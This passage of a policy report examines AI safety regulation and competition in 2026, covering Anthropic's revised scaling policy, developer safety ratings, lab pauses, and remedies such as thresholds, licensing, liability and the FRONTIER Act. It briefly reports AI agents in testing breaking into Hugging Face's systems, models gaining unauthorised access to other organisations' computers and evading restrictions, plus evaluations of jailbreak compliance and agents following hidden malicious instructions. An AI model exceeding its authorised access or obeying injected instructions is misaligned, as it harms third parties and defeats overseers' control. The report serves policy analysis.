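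The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, publish a list of safety goals, and report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It recommends stronger measures for everyone, such as security good enough to stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model, but no longer promises to adopt them alone.

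Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that one company's pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is almost exactly link 5 of the argument about lighter rules. But Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it changed its policy in anticipation of what rivals might do.

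In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons, only partly connected with competition:

- Its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- Governments had become less interested in safety rules.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to put in place alone. The highest security level defined by RAND, a research organisation, is "currently not possible", according to RAND itself.

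Applying the same law to every developer would help with the first two reasons only indirectly, and it wouldn't help where the required security is impossible. Anthropic also said that the protections it introduced in May 2025 came at "reasonable costs", so it was worried about future safeguards rather than those it already had.

Anthropic still promises that, in some circumstances, it will delay a "highly capable" model, such as one that could double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table follows from what Anthropic left out.

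| Anthropic's situation | Has it promised to delay until the model is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
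| At least one such competitor can't show this, or Anthropic doesn't know | No |

One careless competitor that can build an equally powerful model is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise. This is the closest any developer's documents come to linking a careless entrant to an incumbent's lower standards. However, a large company under the strictest rules would have the same effect as a new, small or exempt one if it couldn't show that its model was safe.

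Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their models safe, and that these bodies try not to burden smaller developers unnecessarily. It therefore doesn't object in general to lighter rules for small firms. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy, then came to see it more favourably. They pointed out that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguards and that an escape clause in the old policy had always made its promises conditional. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. They were most concerned about the loss of the promise to pause, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely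 to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. If that happened, the decline in standards would have started with an established company known for caution rather than a new entrant.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's honesty but wrote that the company was giving up on hard commitments, and that people had relied on the earlier ones when making important decisions.

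*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had reached its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably hadn't reached the threshold. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's old policy had used much the same measure for the higher of its two research thresholds. Under the new policy, reaching the threshold calls for more monitoring, security research and outside review of risk reports, but not for a pause. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require slower progress.

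### Shorter tests and late reports

Policies show what companies say they would do. There is less evidence about whether they have already cut safety work because of rivals.

In the best-known example, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, whereas some testers had had months for GPT-4. The Decoder mentioned the same reports when OpenAI published its new framework that month. Bores's example of shrinking tests therefore has some basis in fact.

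But OpenAI had also changed how it tested. It wrote in the framework that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Automated tests may find the same problems much faster, or they may miss some that a patient expert would find. To find out, someone would have to run both kinds of test on the same model and compare the results.

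Other companies have released models before publishing the safety information that normally comes with them. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a report. Google is among the largest companies in the world and xAI was two years old, but both were racing to release models that beat their rivals'.

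### How entrants and incumbents compare

Two nonprofits have rated developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies on about three dozen indicators, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness, using public documents and a questionnaire. Most of the institute's money came from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. SaferAI, a French organisation supported by philanthropic grants, scores how well a company's published policies match good risk management in other industries.

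| Company | Founded | Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 | SaferAI score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C+ | 33% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 1998 | C | 20% |
| xAI | 2023 | D | 18% |
| Meta | 2004 | D | 22% |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D | – |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | D | – |
| Alibaba | 1999 | D− | – |

The two youngest companies, xAI and DeepSeek, received poor ratings, but so did Meta and Alibaba, which are old and very rich. Anthropic received the best rating even though it is younger than most of the others. These ratings give no reason to expect a new company to be less careful than an old one, but eight companies are too few to rule out a difference.

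Legal exemptions can't explain the gaps either. Both ratings came out before the first of the three American state laws took effect in January 2026, so none of the eight companies had duties under those laws at the time. xAI and Meta now very probably have the same duties in California as the companies with better grades.

Both organisations mostly measure what companies publish, so they give low grades to careful developers that publish little and may give high grades to developers that ignore their own impressive policies. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI. It has no commercial reason to favour any company, but it may grade them all harshly, which would affect the grades more than the ranking.

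Tests of the models themselves show a wider gap. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

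The center is part of the Commerce Department, which funds it and wants American AI to win customers abroad. Its choice of tests may therefore have favoured American models, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The results cover only a few models, now more than a year old, and are not evidence about newer companies in general.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which matters more for safety than the results of any single test. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. If dangerous abilities reached open models with the same lag, a rival-release clause like OpenAI's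 could become relevant a few months after each new generation of models.

### Whether safety has cost developers customers

Anthropic had the highest score in both safety ratings, and its revenue rose about 14-fold in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). During that time it had safeguards that it describes as among the strongest in the industry. If buyers preferred less restricted models, the companies with the best safety ratings should have lost ground instead.

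This is good evidence that a developer can bear the cost of today's safeguards and still grow very fast, but not that customers pay for safety. Many buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because it writes software well, and they might have bought more of a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause while this growth was under way, so the revenue doesn't show what would have happened to a developer that kept such a promise.

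More recent figures are less favourable to Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. For every $100 it earned in the first quarter, it therefore added $145 in the second and about $110 in the third, so growth slowed in dollar terms too. Meanwhile, open models' share of the text processed through Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different AI models, rose from 13% in April to more than half in August.

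Price is the most obvious explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's flagship. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent on Vercel. If that share and the open models' share of the text refer to the same month, Anthropic earned roughly twice as much per unit of text as the open models, or more. Many customers apparently sent routine work to a cheap model and paid extra for difficult work. The figures don't show whether weaker safeguards helped keep the cheap models' prices low or led any customer to choose them.

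The delay that safeguards cause may cost a developer more than the safeguards themselves. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a new model sells well for about six months before rivals overtake it, three extra months of testing could take up half of that period, unless the rivals are also late. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that have fewer constraints. Companies have a legal reason to warn investors of anything that might go wrong, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers a slowdown possible but doesn't show that one has happened.

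Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, whether or not its models sell. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. Its large expected profits give it a lot to lose from an accident, like a bank with a valuable licence. But these bills make a long pause harder to afford, much as thin profits may have led some airlines to have more accidents. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to ask whether the people who can stop a release would still have that power after the company missed a revenue target.

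The US defence department, an important customer of Anthropic, openly demanded fewer restrictions on the company's models. Anthropic doesn't allow them to be used for domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill without human control. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits. Anthropic refused and lost the department as a customer. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days, though it said its contract ruled out the same kinds of use. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's American app chart, so Anthropic may have gained many smaller customers.

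Anthropic's chief executive claims that being careful also helps the company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top", though he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies the other way. Amodei wrote this in the month Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he has an interest in believing it. His claim is still plausible, because a few hundred researchers have more influence over an AI company than the same number of customers, and many of them care about safety.

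Some signs suggest that companies copy each other's precautions. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

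The most serious incidents reported in 2026 happened at large companies with plenty of money and staff. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests.

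Lighter rules for entrants can't have caused these incidents directly, since both companies are in California's strictest tier. No one has shown that pressure from an exempt rival led either company to set up its tests carelessly. The incidents better support the objection that established companies may be more dangerous than new entrants.

These incidents don't show that smaller companies are safer. Large developers have the most capable models and run the most agents, so they have more chances to cause harm. They also look harder for incidents and face more pressure to disclose them. If a small developer's agents broke into someone's computer, the developer might never notice. A fair comparison would need incidents per hour of agent use, much as GAO counted accidents per flight, but no public source has that figure for every developer.

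After these incidents, and sometimes before a release, companies slowed down even though their rivals could have overtaken them:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls.
- On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.
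- On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside security tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.
- In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after agents had got around restrictions, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. It said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.
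- On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

These decisions contradict the strongest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, in which competition prevents any company from stopping first. OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic launched a new flagship model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September.

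Most of the pauses, however, lasted weeks and followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies. An agent that exceeds its instructions can damage the customer's own systems, so a company that holds one back may be protecting its sales. Shelving a model that worked well for customers but could help a stranger make a weapon would be a harder test, because the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. OpenAI's caution with Astra in August is closer to that test, but the company began releasing Astra less than a month later, with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

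The pauses had no obvious effect on OpenAI's sales. A report in mid-August put its annual recurring revenue above $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Even if both figures are right, they don't rule out a later loss of revenue, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pauses and any loss would appear only when it had fewer new ones to sell.

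Some safety work also went faster than planned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged for itself whether it had met it. Still, a company cutting its safety work to keep up with rivals would be more likely to miss such deadlines.

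### Why nobody can isolate the effect of exemptions

Developers were competing, and making their safety policies depend on what rivals did, before there were any exemptions to exploit. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024 and OpenAI added one in April 2025, both before any of the state laws took effect. Eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it attributed the change to competition in general and didn't mention exempt companies.

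The laws may also have led developers to separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties separately from its voluntary policy. Anthropic has a separate document for this purpose too. OpenAI explains that its voluntary policy uses different definitions and goes beyond the law in places. Keeping ambitious promises out of the legally required framework may also reduce the risk of a fine in California. If so, the law has changed how the largest developers make promises, and the change did not depend on competition from an exempt rival.

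It is also too early to expect clear effects. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others describe California as still beginning to implement its law a year after it passed. They see the law partly as a way to produce the evidence needed for later rules.

There may never be enough companies for a convincing statistical test. Suppose that, of the 12 companies with safety frameworks, six faced strong competition from exempt entrants and six didn't, and that four of the first group weakened their safeguards but only one of the second did. If exemptions had no effect and five of the 12 were going to weaken their safeguards anyway, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight.

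An exempt entrant that threatens one of the largest AI developers threatens them all, because they sell similar products to the same customers all over the world. That leaves no similar group of unaffected companies for comparison. Economists could compare German trades that lost a licensing rule with trades that kept it, and American counties where banks faced heavier burdens with counties where the burdens were lighter.

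## Proposed remedies and how well the evidence supports them

There may never be enough AI developers to test statistically whether lighter rules weaken safety, so lawmakers can't wait for such a test. They have to judge remedies mostly by evidence from other industries and by which step each remedy would prevent in the argument that lighter rules weaken safety: (1) a safety duty costs something, (2) the entrant avoids the cost, (3) buyers don't reward safety, (4) the entrant gains customers, (5) careful firms cut their safety or shrink, and (6) lawmakers lower the general standard.

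### Where to draw the line

Any law that treats developers differently needs a threshold, which determines which entrants avoid the cost. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) made the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's case against thresholds based on how a company trains its model. They argued that thresholds based on model size or computing power soon go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for models with more than 1 billion parameters, and two years later almost every competitive model was larger. They also argued that a threshold based on training cost is hard to apply, because one company may train a base model and another fine-tune or distil it, and because, by their estimate, up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run.

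They preferred a revenue threshold because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. They thought the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal was too low, but that the $100 billion threshold in a Texas proposal would probably still separate start-ups from larger companies. However, a $100 billion threshold would currently exempt both OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither had that much revenue in 2025.

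Revenue is a reasonable measure of which companies can afford to comply with a duty, but it doesn't reliably show which could cause a disaster. A compute threshold would cover start-ups, which is a defect only if those start-ups are harmless. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in start-ups with few sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, so it could profit directly from a rule that exempts companies without sales, though its point about outdated thresholds is still a good one.

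Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a different threshold. Its rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include companies that rely on investors' money. Anthropic is well above these figures and may want the same rules for its smaller rivals. However, it has raised the revenue threshold fivefold from the roughly $100 million in an earlier proposal (PPC Land, *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*).

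Anthropic also suggested adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may come to need less computing power. This threshold would be based on the harm a model could do, but someone would have to test each model to learn whether the law's testing requirements applied to it. A cheap first test could help. Suppose 50 developers each pay $200,000 for a basic test, and eight have models that fail. If those eight then owe further duties costing $5 million each, the total is $50 million, compared with $250 million if all 50 owed the full duties. The saving would be worthwhile only if the basic test seldom missed a dangerous model.

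In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean W. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for regulating the developer as a whole instead of each model. The rules could apply, for example, once a developer's research spending passes a set amount. Many dangers depend on a company's practices, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them before release.

The leading bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines these thresholds. A developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP counts as "large" only if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The sponsors' June draft used a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The newer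 threshold would cover many start-ups soon after they begin selling, but because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests, a start-up with no sales would still be exempt from the heavier duties, however much it spends.

The table applies each line to two invented companies with no revenue. The first spends $2 billion a year on research and offers free use of a model it trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. The second has spent $20 million distilling a rival's model into one of its own, using 5×10^24 FLOP.

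| Line | Well-funded start-up | Company with a cheap distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (EU, 10^25 FLOP) | Covered | Exempt from the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model |
| Revenue alone (for example, $500 million) | Exempt | Exempt |
| Compute and revenue (California, New York and Illinois) | Basic duties only | Exempt |
| Compute, and either revenue or research spending (Anthropic) | Covered | Exempt |
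| Compute, and both revenue and research spending (FRONTIER Act) | Basic duties only | Exempt |
| Capability | Covered if tests find dangerous abilities | Covered if tests find dangerous abilities |
| The developer's total research spending (for example, $1 billion a year) | Covered | Exempt |

Because Anthropic's proposal joins its criteria with "or", it handles well-funded start-ups better than the FRONTIER Act does. Only a capability threshold, or a regulator able to designate individual models, would cover a developer that follows the leaders at low cost.

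Some details of the FRONTIER Act would make its threshold harder to exploit. Officials would apply it on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company couldn't keep its lighter duties until the following January. Spending would count regardless of how the company's accountants classify it, which should make it harder to report figures just below the threshold, as some French firms may have done.

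Other details would weaken the line. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods brought dangerous models below 10^26 FLOP, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. The bill's definition of an affiliate also mentions only control through an intermediary, so a court might read it as excluding a subsidiary that a company owns directly.

### Basic duties for every frontier developer

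Tiered regulation could impose a few basic duties on every developer and more on riskier ones. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, bases its tiers more on size than on risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model's capabilities, uses and risk assessments. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Developers in the third tier, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to keep assessing whether their precautions are good enough.

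Basic duties break link 2, at least for those duties. The best support comes from the licensing of American midwives, which reduced deaths in childbirth. A minimum standard for every seller also ended undertreatment in the laboratory market. But both rules required competent work, whereas the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act mainly requires reports, and reporting won't prevent harm unless developers also follow safe practices.

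The usual objection is that even a basic duty has a fixed cost, which weighs more on a small company. How much more depends on the training compute above which the duty applies. Suppose a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, then costs about $140 million, and a $2 million safety test adds 1.4%. At 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, training costs about $14 million and the same test adds 14%. The objection is therefore weak above the American threshold and stronger near the European one.

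One strong power in the FRONTIER Act applies to frontier developers of any size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The first order would last up to 45 days and later ones up to 90. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. An order would also cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. It would therefore probably not apply to an independent start-up that had distilled the model.

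Outside assessments might also weaken link 5. Anthropic's promise to delay a very powerful model depends partly on evidence that its competitors are careful. Licensed assessors could supply that evidence if developers could see their conclusions. But the bill requires these assessments only in its top tier, and Anthropic might no longer be bound by its promise if even one start-up had an equally capable model and no assessment.

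These duties fall on the company that trains a model rather than the company that adapts it, so they are unlikely to backfire as a weak rule can in the supply-chain model.

### Closer supervision in the first years

A regulator can also give entrants the same duties as everyone else and check on them more often, as American regulators have done with new airlines and trucking companies. Closer supervision addresses the part of link 2 that comes from weak enforcement. Neither the FRONTIER Act's tiers nor Anthropic's proposed line depends on a developer's age.

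A company's age may be the wrong basis for extra AI inspections, since established companies had the most serious reported incidents of 2026 and some of the poorest safety ratings. Extra inspections could also discourage investors from backing new entrants.

Growth would probably be a better trigger for inspections than age, as the record of new commuter airlines and ValuJet suggests. An AI regulator could inspect a developer when it trains its first model above the threshold, and again whenever its number of users grows tenfold. A company that grew from 100,000 users to 100 million would then get three further inspections. Most of the burden would fall on the regulator, which could run short of inspectors, as the American aviation regulator did after 1978.

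Nobody has convincingly measured whether the trucking programme prevents crashes, so the case for copying it rests mainly on evidence about when new firms have safety problems.

### Licensing, and the charge of capture

A licence goes further, because a company can't operate without one. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed federal charters for AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Companies would have to renew their charters every 10 years, and those valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both.

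Licensing would break link 2 and stop a careless entrant from winning customers. Like a valuable bank licence, a charter would also give developers something to lose, but only if the government were willing to revoke it after a serious accident. The ten-year wait for a renewal decision is long for this industry.

Critics of licensing say incumbents will use it to keep out competitors. A vote in Congress would favour companies with experienced lobbyists, and a start-up valued at $1 billion may have only a few dozen employees. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Existing firms might also win an exemption, as German tilers did in 2020.

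Licensing midwives appears to have saved lives even though doctors had campaigned for it, which partly answers the concern about regulatory capture. An agency that applied the same published tests to old and new developers would be harder to capture than a series of votes on individual companies.

The FRONTIER Act would license outside assessors instead of developers. Assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

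This arrangement moves the risk of capture to the assessor. An assessor with five clients could lose a fifth of its income by annoying one of them. The leniency of state bank supervisors gives some reason for concern. Anthropic calls the danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate assessors and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund.

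### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, even to people who aren't its customers. Skipping a precaution then saves less money, which weakens links 2 and 3. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed compulsory insurance and strict liability for some AI harms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for AI liability rules.

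Liability alone does little to restrain a small company, because the company can't pay for a large disaster. In the earlier example of a small DNA company, screening orders reduced its expected lawsuit losses by only $4,000 a year. If the law required $1 billion of insurance and premiums matched the risk, the company would pay $1 million a year without screening and $200,000 with it. The $800,000 saved on premiums would easily justify spending $102,000 on screening.

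The case for insurance is weakest in assuming that premiums will match the risk. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices. If they can't tell careful developers from careless ones, they will charge both the same, and being careful won't lower a developer's premium. Assessors' reports could help insurers tell them apart, so insurance would probably work better alongside outside assessment than in place of it.

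The amount of cover is also hard to set. The federal minimum for most freight carriers has been $750,000 since the 1980s, although medical costs have risen greatly since then. American nuclear plants each carry about $500 million of private cover, and the industry shares further losses up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A $100 billion disaster would exceed that total. Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that a developer pays for part of the risk while the developer still exists.

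The FRONTIER Act would keep general state laws on negligence and product liability, as long as they don't single out AI developers. It would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That may persuade cautious organisations to become assessors, but it also removes a reason for them to be thorough. Anthropic's framework says complying with federal rules shouldn't protect a developer from liability.

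### Public help with compliance costs

If the problem with equal rules is their fixed cost, the government can pay part of that cost instead of exempting small firms. This would weaken link 1 for the entrant while keeping the precaution. The EU gives small firms priority access to supervised testing. Anthropic recommends government or pooled funding for outside evaluators. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have given the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years.

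Sharing safety work can reduce its total cost, while a grant to one company only moves the cost to taxpayers. Suppose a reliable test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons costs $2 million to design and $100,000 to run. If 20 developers each design and run their own, they spend $42 million. If a public agency designs one test for all of them, the total is $4 million. A common test also makes results easier to compare, though developers may train their models to pass it.

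Taxpayers may reasonably object to helping a start-up that has raised $5 billion. A revenue limit on aid would still let that start-up qualify, so the limit should also count money from investors. The economic theory of fixed costs supports public help, but research on small-firm exemptions has not directly tested whether subsidised firms cause less harm than exempt ones.

### Conditions for foreign developers

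A government can require foreign developers to meet its standards before they sell to its citizens. The EU already does this for the most capable models, and the FRONTIER Act would cover any frontier developer operating in American "interstate or foreign commerce". These requirements break link 2 for entrants from countries with lighter rules. They also weaken link 6, because a country can protect its citizens without persuading other governments to regulate. The record of port inspections supports this approach.

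Software, especially an open-weight model, is harder to stop at the border than a ship. But most businesses prefer not to run large models on their own computers, so a government could bar cloud companies and app stores from offering a covered model until its developer had filed the required reports. Determined criminals could still get the model, but the developer would lose sales and so have less reason to ignore the rules.

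The condition also has to apply to the models concerned. The FRONTIER Act has the same compute threshold as the state laws, so a foreign developer could sell a model below that threshold, like DeepSeek's V3, without any frontier duties.

Congress has focused more on the chips that Chinese developers need. Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were trying to add export limits to the annual defence bill, and that the Commerce Department had acted against Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad. Such limits may slow a careless developer, but they give it no reason to test its models.

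### A national floor or a national ceiling

Congress could pre-empt state law with a floor, which sets a national minimum and lets states demand more, or with a ceiling, which bars states from going further than national law. Either can stop states from attracting developers by offering weaker rules, but a ceiling also stops states from closing gaps that Congress has left.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill was aimed at. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws.

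The bill's ban on new state duties covers far more developers than its own duties do. The ban protects anyone who trains or owns an AI model, while the duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. New York, for example, couldn't restore the rule on distilled models that it repealed in 2026, even though no federal rule would replace it. The bill would therefore turn a gap in the state laws into a national exemption for low-cost followers.

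Supporters of a ceiling say that differences between state rules are hardest on small companies. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, made this argument at a December discussion (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. Replacing the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would save developers much less, because those laws are already so similar.

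Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections. A strong federal law would give states less reason to add their own. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to freezing state rules for three years because AI changes so quickly. That time limit comes from the June draft, and the pre-emption section of the July bill has no end date.

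On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would replace the ceiling with a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who would decide whether a state law was more protective. That could be hard to judge if, for instance, a state required faster reports but about fewer kinds of incident. States could still compete by enforcing the floor less strictly, as they have with pollution rules.

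### Anthropic's draft and the start-up objection

In October 2026, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill of its own. The table compares the FRONTIER Act with that draft as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's reporting. The draft's coverage is taken from Anthropic's June framework, which a company spokesperson said the draft represents.

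| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties as revenue and spending grow | Models above 10^25 FLOP, if AI revenue exceeds $500 million or research spending $1 billion a year |
| Outside review | Yearly audits for large developers; continuing assessment for very large ones | Periodic review by registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
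| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones objected that the draft would let the government stop only models that threatened more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage, and that dangers such as fraud wouldn't count. The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds for emergency orders, but its list of dangerous conduct includes theft and extortion.

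In its June framework, Anthropic said Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. It is hard to tell from news reports whether the draft meets that standard.

David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, made the opposite complaint. He wrote that the 10^25 FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the threshold, because training a model at that level costs about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier. Many start-ups can afford that, and the cost is likely to fall.

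But the June framework also requires $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If the draft keeps that condition, a start-up with $50 million in sales and $200 million in research spending would be exempt no matter what models it trained. "Most of Silicon Valley" would then be a large exaggeration. The draft would still cover a few start-ups, mainly those that have raised billions of dollars from investors, which a revenue threshold misses.

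Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. He hadn't agreed to her changes, and she hadn't released the full text. Anthropic's proposal was still an "early, private draft" on 5 November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

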